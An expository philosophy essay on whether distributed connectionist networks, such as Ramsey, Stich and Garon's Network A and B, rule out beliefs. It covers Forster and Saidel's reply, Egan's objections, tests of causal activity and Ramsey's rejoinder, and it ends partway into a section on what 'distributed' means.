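# Networks Built to Store Propositions Separably, and Whether Small Networks Can Show That Connectionism Rules Out Belief

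## The argument that some neural networks leave no room for beliefs

Connectionism is a movement in cognitive science whose members try to explain perception, memory and thought with artificial neural networks, which are simplified models of the brain. It flourished in the 1980s, and philosophers soon asked what its success would mean for the ordinary view that people act because of what they believe and want. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs. They built two very small networks to illustrate the point. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied with a network meant to show that facts stored in the same units can still have separate effects. Other critics doubt that networks this small reveal much about connectionism. Both replies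 depend on what exactly the 1990 argument requires and on how its two networks work.

### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit has a level of activity, which is just a number, and passes it along its connections to other units. Input units receive the data and output units deliver the result. Between them lie hidden units, whose activity depends on the units that feed them. Every connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects the next; if the weight is negative, activity in the first unit holds the second one down. Many networks also have a bias for each hidden and output unit, a number that makes the unit easier or harder to activate whatever its inputs are. To find a unit's activity, one multiplies the activity of each sending unit by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and the bias, and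 usually squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$a_j = f\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activity of the receiving unit, $b_j$ is its bias, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from sending unit $i$, and $f$ is the squeezing function. In a feedforward network, activity passes from input to output without loops, so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the same input always produces the same output.

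Modellers rarely choose the weights by hand. Backpropagation is the most widely used method for setting them from examples. The modeller starts with random weights, presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Training typically takes hundreds of thousands of such rounds. The result is a long list of numbers that contains whatever the network has learned.

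Networks differ in how easily one can say where they store a particular item. With localist encoding, an item has its own unit or small group of units. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of a network in which one unit stands for dogs, another stands for fur, and the fur unit always becomes active when the dog unit does. The two units and the link between them can then count as the network's representation that all dogs have fur. With distributed encoding, each item is spread over many units or weights, and each of these serves many items. Training tends to produce distributed encoding. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg's NETtalk, a 1987 network that turns English text into speech sounds, came to represent consonants and vowels as different patterns of activity across all its hidden units, with no single hidden unit for either category.

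### What an eliminativist denies

An eliminativist about some kind of thing holds that things of that kind do not exist. Nearly everyone is an eliminativist about witches, for example. *Eliminative Materialism* (Ramsey 2024), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the corresponding view about the mind, which is that common sense is deeply wrong about it and that some or all of the mental states common sense recognises do not exist.

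Philosophers call the common-sense understanding of the mind folk psychology, and many of them treat it as a theory that postulates beliefs and desires. Even if this theory is wrong in many places, it doesn't follow that beliefs don't exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody infers that the planets he wrote about did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues therefore rely on Steven Savitt's 1974 distinction between two kinds of theory change. In an ontologically conservative change, scientists keep the things the old theory described and correct the description. For example, physicists identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation and never concluded that there was no light. In an ontologically radical change, scientists conclude that the things the old theory postulated do not exist. Physicists once explained heat by caloric, an elastic fluid. They later explained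 it as the motion of molecules, and nothing in that account was enough like a fluid to be called caloric.

Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general rule for telling the two kinds of theory change apart. One looks for something in the new theory that might be identical to the old thing, and if everything there seems deeply different, one concludes that the old thing doesn't exist. They call this a judgment call, and philosophers judge it differently. William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of what common sense attributes to beliefs and still say that he was talking about beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues answer that on such a liberal view, phlogiston would exist too, since one could always say that this substance, which chemists before Lavoisier invoked to explain burning, was oxygen and that they were wrong about many of its properties.

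### Propositional modularity

The argument therefore requires a feature so central to belief that a state without it would not be a belief. Ramsey and colleagues use three claims, which together they call propositional modularity: beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause other mental states and behaviour. A state is functionally discrete if it can come and go, or be active or inactive, separately from other states of the same kind.

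The claim about meaning is that the generalisations people make about one another depend on what each belief is about. For example, someone who sees a dog nearby typically comes to believe that there is a dog nearby. Someone who believes that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learns that there is snow there, typically comes to expect the train to be late.

The standard example of discreteness is Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator but having forgotten nothing else. People find this story coherent. Ramsey and colleagues allow that a belief may need a background (a person who had never heard of cars or refrigerators could not have this one), but they hold that someone with that background can gain or lose the belief on its own. Egan thinks this last claim is slightly too strong, though she accepts the rest. In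 her version, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, and so he also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Beliefs may therefore be gained or lost in small groups.

Two further cases concern causes. Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. She goes to the office. Either pair of belief and desire might have caused her to go, or both might have, and on the common-sense view there is a fact about which of these happened. Perhaps she went only because she wanted to see the assistant. Her wish to send e-mail was then causally inert on this occasion, even though it would have taken her to the office had the assistant been away.

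Inspector Clouseau's case is similar, but involves an inference rather than an action. The butler has said that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train has been taken out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have based this conclusion on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He could have known about the hotel for months without using that knowledge here. The most important requirement for what follows is that there should be a fact about which stored beliefs produced a given conclusion on a given occasion.

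Most models of memory before connectionism met that demand easily. In a semantic network like the ones Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and a search through the network may end without activating that node.

### The networks the argument applies to

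Ramsey and colleagues do not aim at connectionism as a whole. A model must meet three conditions before the argument applies to it.

1. The encoding in its weights and biases is widely distributed, so that one cannot isolate the part that represents a particular proposition.
2. Its hidden units have no comfortable symbolic reading. No single unit, and no small group of them, stands for dogs or for fur. Ramsey and colleagues take the word "subsymbolic" for this from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky.
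3. Its makers offer it as a model of cognition itself, and do not offer it merely as an account of the machinery on which cognition runs.

The third condition concerns how people use a network. A word processor runs on transistors, and no transistor is a paragraph, but the document still has paragraphs. Similarly, if a network only shows how neurons might carry out a program that contains beliefs, it gives no reason to deny that there are beliefs. The argument works only if the network competes with older models at their own level, so that a connectionist theory of memory and a semantic-network theory of memory cannot both be right. Many connectionists did see their work as competing in this way. Smolensky compared the relation between connectionist and traditional models to the relation between quantum and classical mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues prefer a comparison with the kinetic and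 caloric theories of heat, because the move to quantum mechanics was arguably conservative and they think the move to connectionism would be radical.

They also say that the three conditions do not set a sharp boundary. It is enough for their purposes that a significant class of models meets the conditions.

### Network A

As an example, they trained a feedforward network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit to tell true sentences from false ones. They encoded each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, one digit per input unit. The first eight digits represent the animal the sentence is about, and the last eight represent the property attributed to it. The training set had sixteen sentences, ten true and six false. In the table, a dash marks a combination that was not in the set.

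| Predicate | Code | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| have paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| have fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| have legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| have scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| have fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| have gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |

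An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network with backpropagation until its output was consistently above .9 for each true sentence and below .1 for each false one.

These codes have a pattern that is not visible in the English sentences. The last six digits work as three pairs. Scales, fins and gills each switch on one pair, fur, paws and legs each switch on two, and fleas switches on all three. Every training sentence about dogs or cats is true if its predicate switches on two or three pairs and false if it switches on one. The reverse holds for fish. The network needs hidden units because of this pattern. Adding the pair for fins to the pair for scales gives the code for legs, and that addition has to turn a true sentence about fish into a false one and a false sentence about dogs into a true one. If the input units fed the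 output unit directly, the fins pair would push the output in the same direction for every animal, so no choice of weights could produce both changes.

The trained network amounts to 73 numbers: 64 weights into the hidden units, 4 from there to the output, and 5 biases. The diagrams in the 1990 paper, reprinted in Bermúdez's anthology *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006), give some of them. The first hidden unit has a bias of 94, and its sixteen incoming weights range from −241 to 57. When the input is "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and the output is 97 hundredths, which is above the .9 mark.

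Ramsey and colleagues also tested the network on sentences outside the training set. It answered "true" to "Cats have legs" and "false" to "Cats have scales", and they use both results against critics who had said that such networks cannot generalise. Both answers fit the pattern in the codes, since the code for legs switches on two pairs and the code for scales one. A network that had learned the pattern would get them right without a separate record of either sentence. Two test sentences are too few to settle the matter, but Network A may have learned something closer to one rule than to sixteen entries. If so, it is not very surprising that no part of it corresponds to a single entry.

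In one sense the network has clearly stored the sixteen truths and falsehoods, because it gives the right answer to each. But each answer involves many of the weights, biases and hidden units at once, and each weight contributes to the answers for many sentences. No distinct part of the network represents "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues therefore conclude that "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of one particular proposition played a causal role in producing an output. In Clouseau's case, that question had to have an answer.

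### Network B

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs", with the code 11110000 11001000 and the answer "true". In a semantic network, the added sentence would be one identifiable new node, but nobody can identify such a part in Network B. The weight from the third input unit to the first hidden unit is −241 in Network A and 109 in Network B. The weight from the fourth input unit to the same hidden unit is −153 in A and 161 in B, and that hidden unit's bias is 94 in A and 38 in B. The two networks differ throughout, and Ramsey and colleagues find no systematic match between these differences and the added sentence. They add that the many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" share no feature, describable in connectionist terms, that would make "believes that dogs have fur" a projectable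 predicate, one fit for lawlike generalisations.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the added sentence than it looks. Backpropagation starts from random weights, which largely determine what each hidden unit ends up doing, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences could easily differ as much as A and B do. Ramsey and colleagues do not report whether their two networks began from the same weights, and they give no second network trained on the original sixteen sentences. They also did not teach the finished Network A one more fact, which would be closer to what happens when somebody tells Henry where the keys are. The comparison shows that one cannot find "Fish have eggs" by comparing the two networks' weights, but how much of the difference is due to that sentence remains unknown.

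### The argument step by step

Put as a series of steps, and following Egan's reconstruction in the main, the argument runs as follows.

1. Folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity: beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and play causal roles in particular episodes of thought and action.
2. A network that meets the three conditions has no functionally discrete part or state that represents an individual proposition.
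3. Therefore one cannot sensibly say of such a network that the representation of a particular proposition was causally active, or causally inert, in producing a given output.
4. Therefore nothing in such a network is a plausible candidate for being a belief.
5. Therefore, if networks of this kind give the best account of human memory, the change from folk psychology is ontologically radical, and beliefs do not exist.

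Egan accepts the second step for a wide range of networks but rejects the move to the third. That move is valid only if a representation must be a discrete, identifiable structure in order to cause anything, and she finds no argument for that in the 1990 paper. A representation can be spread over many units and still have effects. She compares it to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a single item with a distinct effect, though the chemical structures that make it up may have no discrete role from a biochemist's point of view. Something can therefore be discrete at one level of description without being discrete at the level below. This seems right, but it doesn't explain how to tell, in a case like Clouseau's, that one stored proposition helped cause a particular output on a particular occasion and another did not.

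Some philosophers also doubt the first step, including Stich, one of the three people who proposed it. Andy Clark, following Daniel Dennett, held that ordinary talk of belief makes no claims about a person's inner workings. If so, no discovery about those workings could refute it. Stich (1994) did not accept this account of belief in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, his review of Clark's book. But he conceded that philosophers, himself included, had been making claims about what ordinary people think without investigating it, and that the question needed "serious empirical work".

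Ramsey and colleagues themselves considered two places in the network where beliefs might be. One is the pattern of activity across the hidden units. For "Dogs have fur" this pattern is (21, 75, 73, 12), a point in a four-dimensional space, and each sentence has its own point. They object that beliefs outlast these patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, and a network can have only one such pattern at a time.

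The other candidate is the network's standing disposition to produce that pattern. The disposition lasts even when the pattern is absent, as a sugar cube stays soluble when there is no water around. They reply by returning to the Clouseau example. A network may be disposed to react in one way to the sentence about the train and in another to the sentence about the hotel. Because the same weights underlie both dispositions, they see no way to make sense of the claim that the first helped to produce the network's reaction to some third sentence while the second played no part. The argument depends mostly on this reply, which would fail if someone found a way to separate the contributions of dispositions that share their weights.

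Ramsey and colleagues insist from their first pages that their conclusion is conditional. They argue that if connectionist models of this sort are correct, there are no beliefs. They do not claim that the models are correct (they thought it too early to tell), and so they do not claim that there are no beliefs. A reader who finds the denial of belief absurd can conclude instead that human memory does not work like this. For that reason, they expected Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two prominent critics of connectionism, to be quite happy with the argument. The small size of the networks, which they themselves call "tiny toys", does not by itself count against the thesis either, because the conditional would be trivially true if no network of this kind could ever serve as a model of human memory.

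Some critics had challenged the second step by suggesting that the network does store its propositions discretely, in a way that casual inspection does not reveal. An ordinary computer, similarly, may scatter the parts of a sentence over distant memory addresses. Someone looking at the raw contents could hardly find the sentence, but someone who knew the system could erase it without affecting other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concede that networks like theirs might have such a hidden encoding. They have no argument that comes close to ruling it out, and they accept that its discovery would leave their case "seriously undermined". They reply only that a bare possibility is no threat, and that critics must show that such an encoding is likely.

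## Forster and Saidel's network and the test for causal activity

One way to resist the 1990 argument is to deny that common sense takes beliefs to act one at a time. The alternative, as Stich wrote in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), is to show how to determine which of a network's stored propositions are causally active on a given occasion. Forster and Saidel's *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994) takes the second approach and offers a network as a counterexample.

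### The shared-activity principle

Forster and Saidel trace the 1990 argument to one assumption, which can be called the shared-activity principle. The principle is that if a set of units and connections is causally active, every representation it encodes is causally active too. If the principle is true, no network with shared storage can be in Clouseau's position, because the fact about the train could never be causally active while the fact about the hotel, stored in the same place, was inactive.

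Network A has no part that stays inactive while the rest works. Every judgment it makes uses all four hidden units, their four weights to the output, and all five biases. The principle is tempting because in a semantic network, an older model of memory, an inert proposition is a node that the search never reached, and it is natural to look for something similar in a neural network.

The weights from the input units also overlap heavily. An input unit set to 0 passes nothing on, so "Dogs have fur", which switches on eight of the sixteen input units, uses 32 of the 64 weights into the hidden units. "Dogs have fleas" switches on the same eight input units and two more, so every part of the network at work in the first judgment is also at work in the second. If those parts encode "Dogs have fur", then by the shared-activity principle the proposition is active every time the network judges that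 dogs have fleas. On the common-sense view, though, someone can worry about a dog's fleas without drawing on anything they know about its fur.

Ramsey and colleagues don't state the shared-activity principle explicitly, and their official claim is slightly different. They say that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular representation played a causal role, whereas the principle implies that the question makes sense and the answer is always yes. Some of their remarks do suggest the principle, as when they call the disposition behind one activity pattern "functionally inseparable" from the disposition behind another.

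So Forster and Saidel may have made the argument tidier than it was. I doubt this affects the outcome much, because common sense requires some stored beliefs to be active on an occasion while others are inert, and both versions of the argument rule that out. A network would count against both versions if one representation could be shown to be active while another in the same units was inert.

Shared storage alone doesn't establish the principle. Consider a sealed tank of gas on a scale. The same molecules give the gas its mass and its temperature, and all of them press on the tank. The mass affects the reading on the scale and the temperature does not, although the temperature would affect a thermometer. So parts can be active without a particular property of those parts being active. Botterill and Carruthers (1999) use mass and temperature for a related purpose in *The Philosophy of Psychology*,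 pointing out that both figure in physical laws even though two objects with the same mass or temperature need not share a microscopic structure.

Stored propositions resemble each other more than mass resembles temperature, because they all consist of weights and all affect the same outputs. A case with weights is therefore more telling. The following one is an illustration and is not Forster and Saidel's network. Suppose an output unit simply adds up what arrives over two connections, and a positive total means "out of service". A modeller stores the fact about the train by adding 2 to both weights. She stores the fact about the hotel by adding 3 to the first weight and subtracting 3 from the second. The weights are now 5 and −1. To ask about the train she sets both input units to 1, and to ask about the hotel she sets the first to 1 and the second to −1. The totals are:

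$$\text{train: } 5(1) + (-1)(1) = 4 = \underbrace{(2+2)}_{\text{train fact}} + \underbrace{(3-3)}_{\text{hotel fact}}$$

$$\text{hotel: } 5(1) + (-1)(-1) = 6 = \underbrace{(2-2)}_{\text{train fact}} + \underbrace{(3+3)}_{\text{hotel fact}}$$

Both connections are active each time, and each weight stores part of both facts. When the question is about the train, the hotel fact adds 3 over one connection and subtracts 3 over the other. If the modeller deletes the hotel fact, leaving weights of 2 and 2, the answer about the train is still 4, but the answer about the hotel drops to 0. The hotel fact therefore made no difference to the answer about the train, even though every connection that stores it was active.

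A defender of the principle can reply that the hotel fact may have been active twice, with its two effects cancelling out. Similarly, two people who push a car from opposite ends with equal force don't move it, but both are pushing. Whether the fact was inert then depends on what "causally active" means, which the example can't settle by itself. The example does show that one fact can be active while another stored in the same weights is not, at least if an active fact is one that makes a difference to the result.

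### The published descriptions of the network

Egan gives the best outside description of Forster and Saidel's network, in a single sentence written while their paper was still forthcoming. She calls it a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is spread over the network. In their abstract, Forster and Saidel present the network as a counterexample to the shared-activity principle. To be one, it must encode at least two representations in the same units and connections, and one of them must at some point be active while the other is inert.

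Neither description gives the number of units or layers, names the stored propositions, or explains whether Forster and Saidel trained the weights or set them by hand. Neither gives the procedure for adding and deleting a representation, or the grounds for calling one representation active and another inert. The paper's reference list includes an unpublished 1992 manuscript by Forster and J. Elliott on how to analyse hidden units in networks trained by backpropagation, so a trained network with hidden units is a reasonable guess. The list also includes Ellery Eells's 1991 book *Probabilistic Causality*, which suggests that Forster and Saidel thought of causes partly in terms of probabilities.

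Egan's sentence and the abstract address different demands of the 1990 argument. Henry forgets where the car keys are and nothing else, so modelling him requires the ability to add or delete one representation. Clouseau uses one thing he knows and leaves another unused, which requires a contrast between active and inert representations. A network could meet the first demand without meeting the second. A modeller might be able to delete any one item cleanly and still find that, on a given input, a dozen items all push the output the same way, with nothing to show which of them to credit. Clean deletion is still a useful start on the second demand, because the modeller can compare the network's behaviour with and without the item.

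One counterexample is enough to refute a principle about all networks with shared storage, but it doesn't show that there is a fact, in Network A or in others trained like it, about which stored sentences helped to produce an answer. Ramsey and colleagues had asked critics to show that a discrete encoding was likely, and a network designed to have one shows mainly that it is possible. That would still improve on their critics' suggestions, most of which only identified places where such an encoding might be found. The network must also satisfy the 1990 conditions, and Ramsey soon argued that it fails the first because its separable parts are not distributed.

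### Four tests of causal activity

Whatever the network's design, we need a test to tell which of its representations are active and which are inert. At least four tests are available, and they disagree in a case like Alice's. In one version, she goes to the office only to see her assistant, and her wish to send e-mail is a backup that plays no part in her going. A good test should count her wish to see her assistant as active and her wish to send e-mail as inert.

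The simplest test of whether an item is causally active is to remove it, run the system again, and see whether the output changes. This is a natural way to use a network whose items can be deleted one at a time, but it gives the wrong result for Alice, who goes to the office because she wishes to see the assistant. If that wish is removed, she still goes, because her wish to send e-mail takes over, so the test counts the real cause as inert. Removing only the e-mail wish doesn't change the output either. The test is right that this wish is inert, but it doesn't distinguish it from the wish that caused her to go. She stays home only if both wishes are removed.

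A circuit of three units shows the mechanism. One unit stands for the wish to see the assistant and another for the wish to send e-mail, and either can switch on the third, which sends Alice to the office. The e-mail unit gets 1 from its own source and −2 from the assistant unit whenever that unit is on, and it becomes active only if its total is above zero. On the actual occasion, the assistant unit is on, so the e-mail unit's total is −1 and it stays off. Deleting the assistant unit would raise the total to 1, so the e-mail unit would come on and the output would be the same.

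It is also unclear what counts as removing a proposition when storage is distributed. In a semantic network, one erases a node. One could retrain Network A from scratch without "Dogs have fur", using the other fifteen sentences, but the comparison with Network B showed that a fresh run of training may change every weight. It's also quite possible that the retrained network would still answer "true" to "Dogs have fur", since Network A got "Cats have legs" right without ever having seen it. One could instead train the finished network until it answers "false" to "Dogs have fur", but that replaces the proposition with its opposite rather than forgetting it. A distributed network that allows clean deletion, as Egan reports Forster and Saidel's does, would therefore be worth having.

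Under the counterfactual test, an item is causally active on a particular occasion if the output for the same input would have been different without it. In the example with two connections, removing the hotel fact changes the network, which can no longer answer the question about the hotel. But when someone asks about the train, the output would have been the same without that fact, so the fact was inert on that occasion. Andy Clark proposed a test of this sort as a way of saying which beliefs cause an action in a network whose storage is, in his phrase, "inextricably mushy". Stich illustrates it with a man who sees a car crash and dials 999. The man wouldn't have dialled if he hadn't believed there had been a crash, but he would have dialled even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. The first belief was therefore a cause and the second was not, and we can tell this without finding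 a separate part of the network for either.

Stich accepts that result but uses the Clouseau example to object to the test. Even if Clouseau drew his conclusion only from his belief about the train, without that belief he might still have drawn it from what he knew about the hotel. The counterfactual would then be false even though the causal claim is true. Stich adds that such cases aren't rare, because people often have several beliefs that would lead to the same conclusion. Alice's case has the same structure, with wishes in place of beliefs.

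One can repair the counterfactual test by keeping the backup as it actually was. If Alice had not wanted to see the assistant, and her wish to send e-mail had stayed idle, she would not have gone, so her wish to see the assistant counts as active. In the circuit, one deletes the assistant unit while holding the e-mail unit at zero, and the output turns off. The repair works there because each wish has its own unit. If both wishes are spread over the same units, one has to explain what it would be for the e-mail wish to stay idle while those units change. Ramsey and colleagues would answer that nothing would count as its staying idle.

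They also mention that Clouseau may have concluded some time ago that the butler was lying, and may now be reporting that earlier conclusion. If somebody made him forget about the train today, he would give the same answer, even though his belief about the train may have produced the conclusion originally. So the test has to specify whether it is about the original inference or the later report.

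A third approach is to measure how much each item contributes to the output on the actual occasion, without removing anything. In the circuit, the assistant unit supplies all the activity that reaches the output and the e-mail unit supplies none, so the test gives the right answer about both of Alice's wishes. The test can also find that two items each contribute part of the output. In the example with two connections, suppose the question "Is the butler lying?" sets the first input unit to 1 and the second to 0. The train fact then supplies 2 and the hotel fact supplies 3, for a total of 5. Both facts are active, as in the version of Clouseau's story where he uses both.

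For contributions to be this easy to read off, the output must be a plain sum. Most networks squeeze the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and then there may be no unique way to divide up the result. Take an output unit with a bias of −2 that receives 5 from each of two facts, and use the standard squeezing function, $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

| What reaches the output unit | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
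| Bias alone | −2 | 0.12 |
| Bias and either fact | 3 | 0.95 |
| Bias and both facts | 8 | nearly 1.00 |

The fact counted first raises the output by 0.83, and the fact counted second raises it by less than 0.05. The facts are exactly alike, so the difference comes from the order. Averaging over the two orders credits each fact with 0.44, while measuring the contributions before the squeezing credits each with 5, and either choice is a convention. The problem is less serious if we ask only whether a fact was active at all, since a fact that adds nothing to this unit's total adds nothing in either order. But in a network with hidden units, one fact's effect on a hidden unit's activity can depend on the effects the others have already had, and the modeller has to choose how to count those joint effects.

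A feedforward network has no loops, so it always processes the same input in the same way, and no choice of convention can remove this further limitation. If Clouseau relies on the train on one occasion and on the hotel on another, something in the input must differ, such as a trace of what he has just been looking at. Ramsey and colleagues ask for the fact he relies on to be able to change from one occasion to the next. A feedforward network can do that only if its designer includes information about the occasion in the input.

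The last test treats a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect. Eells's book is a detailed development of this idea. In a simple version, one compares how often the effect occurs when the supposed cause is present with how often it occurs when it is absent:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{item}) > P(\text{output} \mid \text{no item})$$

Over a year, Alice is surely more likely to be at the office on days when she has e-mail to send. The test would therefore count her wish to send e-mail as a cause, which is correct as a general claim about Alice but wrong about the one day on which the wish was idle. For this reason, philosophers who work with probabilities, including Eells, treat claims about kinds of events separately from claims about single events. They also require the comparison to hold other causes fixed. Among days when Alice wants to see her assistant, she goes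 to the office whether or not she has e-mail to send, so the e-mail wish no longer raises the probability that she goes. But among days when she has e-mail to send, the same comparison makes her wish to see her assistant look idle too, so the test, like the removal test, counts neither wish as a cause.

Networks like Network A raise a problem for this test. After training, each input fixes the output, so the probability of any output given a single input is 0 or 1. To get intermediate probabilities, a modeller must add random noise or consider a range of inputs. Averages over many inputs show what a stored item tends to do, but the question in the Clouseau case was about one inference.

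The table gives the tests' results for Alice. The correct answer is "active" for the first wish and "inert" for the second.

| Test | Wish to see the assistant | Wish to send e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | inert | inert |
| Counterfactual on this occasion | inert | inert |
| Counterfactual with the other wish kept as it was | active | inert |
| Contribution on this occasion | active | inert |
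| Probability over all days | active | active |
| Probability on days when the other wish is present | inert | inert |

Only the repaired counterfactual and the measurement of contributions give the right result for both wishes, and both require a way to determine what each item was doing on that occasion. This is easy when each item has its own unit. To answer the 1990 argument in full, Forster and Saidel's network must make it possible for items that share units, and being able to delete an item would not be enough.

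### Whether a cause needs a part of its own

Egan objects that a representation can have effects without being a discrete structure. She argues that to answer this objection, Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that distributed representations are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects at all. She adds that researchers who work on such representations don't treat them that way.

In the second stage of her argument, she grants for the sake of argument that the laws of a finished connectionist theory never mention the complicated states that amount to particular beliefs. It still wouldn't follow that beliefs cause nothing, because the laws of a lower-level science seldom mention the structures that matter to a higher-level one. She illustrates this with the sickle-cell gene, an example she owes to the philosopher Robert McCauley. Geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease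 whether or not any law of biochemistry mentions it.

The sickle-cell gene is a poor model for a belief scattered over thousands of weights, because it is a stretch of DNA in a known place, about as discrete as a part can be. Egan says that biochemists had no characterisation of the gene, but Vernon Ingram had shown in the 1950s that sickle-cell haemoglobin differs from the normal kind by one amino acid, and later work traced this to a change of a single letter in the DNA. Her narrower point still holds, since chemistry has no law about that stretch in particular, and biologists single it out because of what it does in the body.

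Botterill and Carruthers have examples that support her case better. Something works as an aerofoil if it is rigid enough and has the right shape, whatever its material. People can all love bananas even though they probably have nothing in common that a neurophysiologist would recognise as a kind. On their view, a kind is real if its members have similar lawlike causes and effects. These examples give good reason to think that a belief could have regular effects in different people even if it consisted of different weights in each, but they don't help with two beliefs that consist of the same weights in one person.

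Egan also points out that the older, symbolic models are in the same position one level down, since nobody expects each symbol to correspond to a discrete piece of the brain, and nobody rejects the models on that account. She thinks the 1990 paper was wrong to require one account for two kinds of belief. Standing beliefs are those a person has while not using them, and a network's learning history and connection strengths might explain them. Occurrent beliefs are those at work in a particular episode, and the current pattern of activity in the hidden units might explain them. Symbolic models need a similar division, she argues, because they don't have room for a separate data structure for everything a person believes. Their defenders store some beliefs explicitly and treat the rest as dispositions, but they have not explained how a dispositional belief comes to play a part in a train of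 thought.

An eliminativist can concede most of this and still argue that we can't attribute an answer to one stored proposition rather than another. He doesn't have to hold that distributed representations are epiphenomenal, since what Network A has stored obviously affects its answers. Geneticists can attribute effects to the sickle-cell gene by comparing people who have it with people who don't, and they can trace those effects from the altered haemoglobin to the misshapen blood cells. Egan describes no comparable procedure for "Dogs have fur" in Network A. Her account of occurrent beliefs doesn't supply one either, because the pattern in the hidden units corresponds to whatever sentence the network is processing. When the sentence is about the butler, we can't tell from the pattern alone whether the network used what it had stored about the train or about the hotel.

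I think this is the best answer available to the eliminativist, and it leaves the two sides closer than they first seem. Egan is right that separate effects don't require separate parts, and Ramsey and colleagues are right that common sense requires separate effects. General remarks about levels of description can't establish that a given network has such effects; that takes an actual network and a procedure for testing it. Egan herself cites Forster and Saidel's network as evidence that functional discreteness is compatible with distributed realisation.

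Egan concludes that folk psychology is compatible with every form of connectionism, because it makes no commitments about how beliefs are realised. One might also distrust a theory that no discovery about cognitive architecture could count against. Botterill and Carruthers, who defend folk psychology, say that the claim that beliefs cause behaviour would be "entirely hollow" if it were consistent with any possible finding about inner processes. They accept that future science could in principle refute it, but bet that it won't. Egan can partly answer this objection, since she holds that beliefs are real inner causes. If psychologists found that behaviour didn't depend on stored information at all, she would presumably have to admit that common sense was wrong. But she allows a much narrower range of possible refutations than Botterill and Carruthers would.

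### Two theories of the same mind

Forster and Saidel end by suggesting that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary theories, each with its own limitations. They expect the two to evolve together in the area where the theories overlap, which they call "normal" psychology.

Learning is a plausible example of a limitation on the folk side. Paul Churchland, who thinks common-sense psychology should already be replaced, has long complained that it can't explain learning or memory. Botterill and Carruthers reply that this isn't a failure, because ordinary people use common-sense psychology to understand why a particular person did a particular thing, not to explain learning or memory. Connectionists, in contrast, have a detailed account of how a network changes with experience. In his dissertation *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism*, Saidel (1993) had argued that explanations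 by beliefs and desires are appropriate for the behaviour of creatures that learn, and that connectionist models account for this kind of learning better than symbolic models do. On this view, the success of connectionism is a reason to keep beliefs. A network theory might explain how Henry came to know that the keys were in the refrigerator, and his belief that they are there would explain why he opens it.

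However, "complementary" can have a weaker or a stronger sense. Botterill and Carruthers think that even if eliminativism were true, people would go on talking about beliefs, much as they use Newtonian mechanics for most engineering although it is strictly false. Folk psychology and connectionism would then be complementary in the weaker sense that both were useful, even though there were no beliefs. Forster and Saidel need the stronger sense, in which both theories are true of the same states where they overlap. If the theories then correct each other, as Forster and Saidel expect, people may have to give up some of what they now think about beliefs. But the change would be ontologically conservative, because they would still accept that beliefs exist, just as astronomers still accepted that planets exist when they moved from Ptolemy's theory to Copernicus's.

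## Ramsey's reply that the separable parts are not distributed

To refute the 1990 argument, Forster and Saidel need a network with distributed storage whose stored items can still act separately. Ramsey's main criticism is that no feature of their network is both truly distributed and able to act on its own. He commented on a draft of their paper at a conference in Montreal in 1992, and his rejoinder directly follows the finished version in the 1994 volume of *Philosophical Psychology*.

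The criticism is a dilemma. Suppose someone identifies a feature of the network with a stored proposition. If that feature can be active or inert on its own, Ramsey will answer that it has its own place in the network, and he never denied that a network with a separate place for each proposition could contain beliefs. If the feature is distributed, he will answer that it can't be active or inert on its own, so it isn't a belief.

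The abstract of the rejoinder mentions several difficulties with the model but describes only this one, and it doesn't identify the discrete features or the distributed ones. The obvious candidates for the discrete features are a hidden unit or a few connections that matter to only one item. The obvious candidates for the distributed features are the weights that serve every item. Egan cites the same network as a case of distributed storage, so she and Ramsey seem to disagree about a matter of fact, though they may only be using the word "distributed" differently.

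### Spread out or shared

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call localist encoding, with one unit for each thing, the most straightforward scheme. There are several ways to depart from it, and connectionists have used "distributed" for more than one of them. Tim van Gelder sorted these uses in a 1991 survey, *What is the "D" in "PDP"?*, which Ramsey cites in his rejoinder. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, another name for connectionism.)

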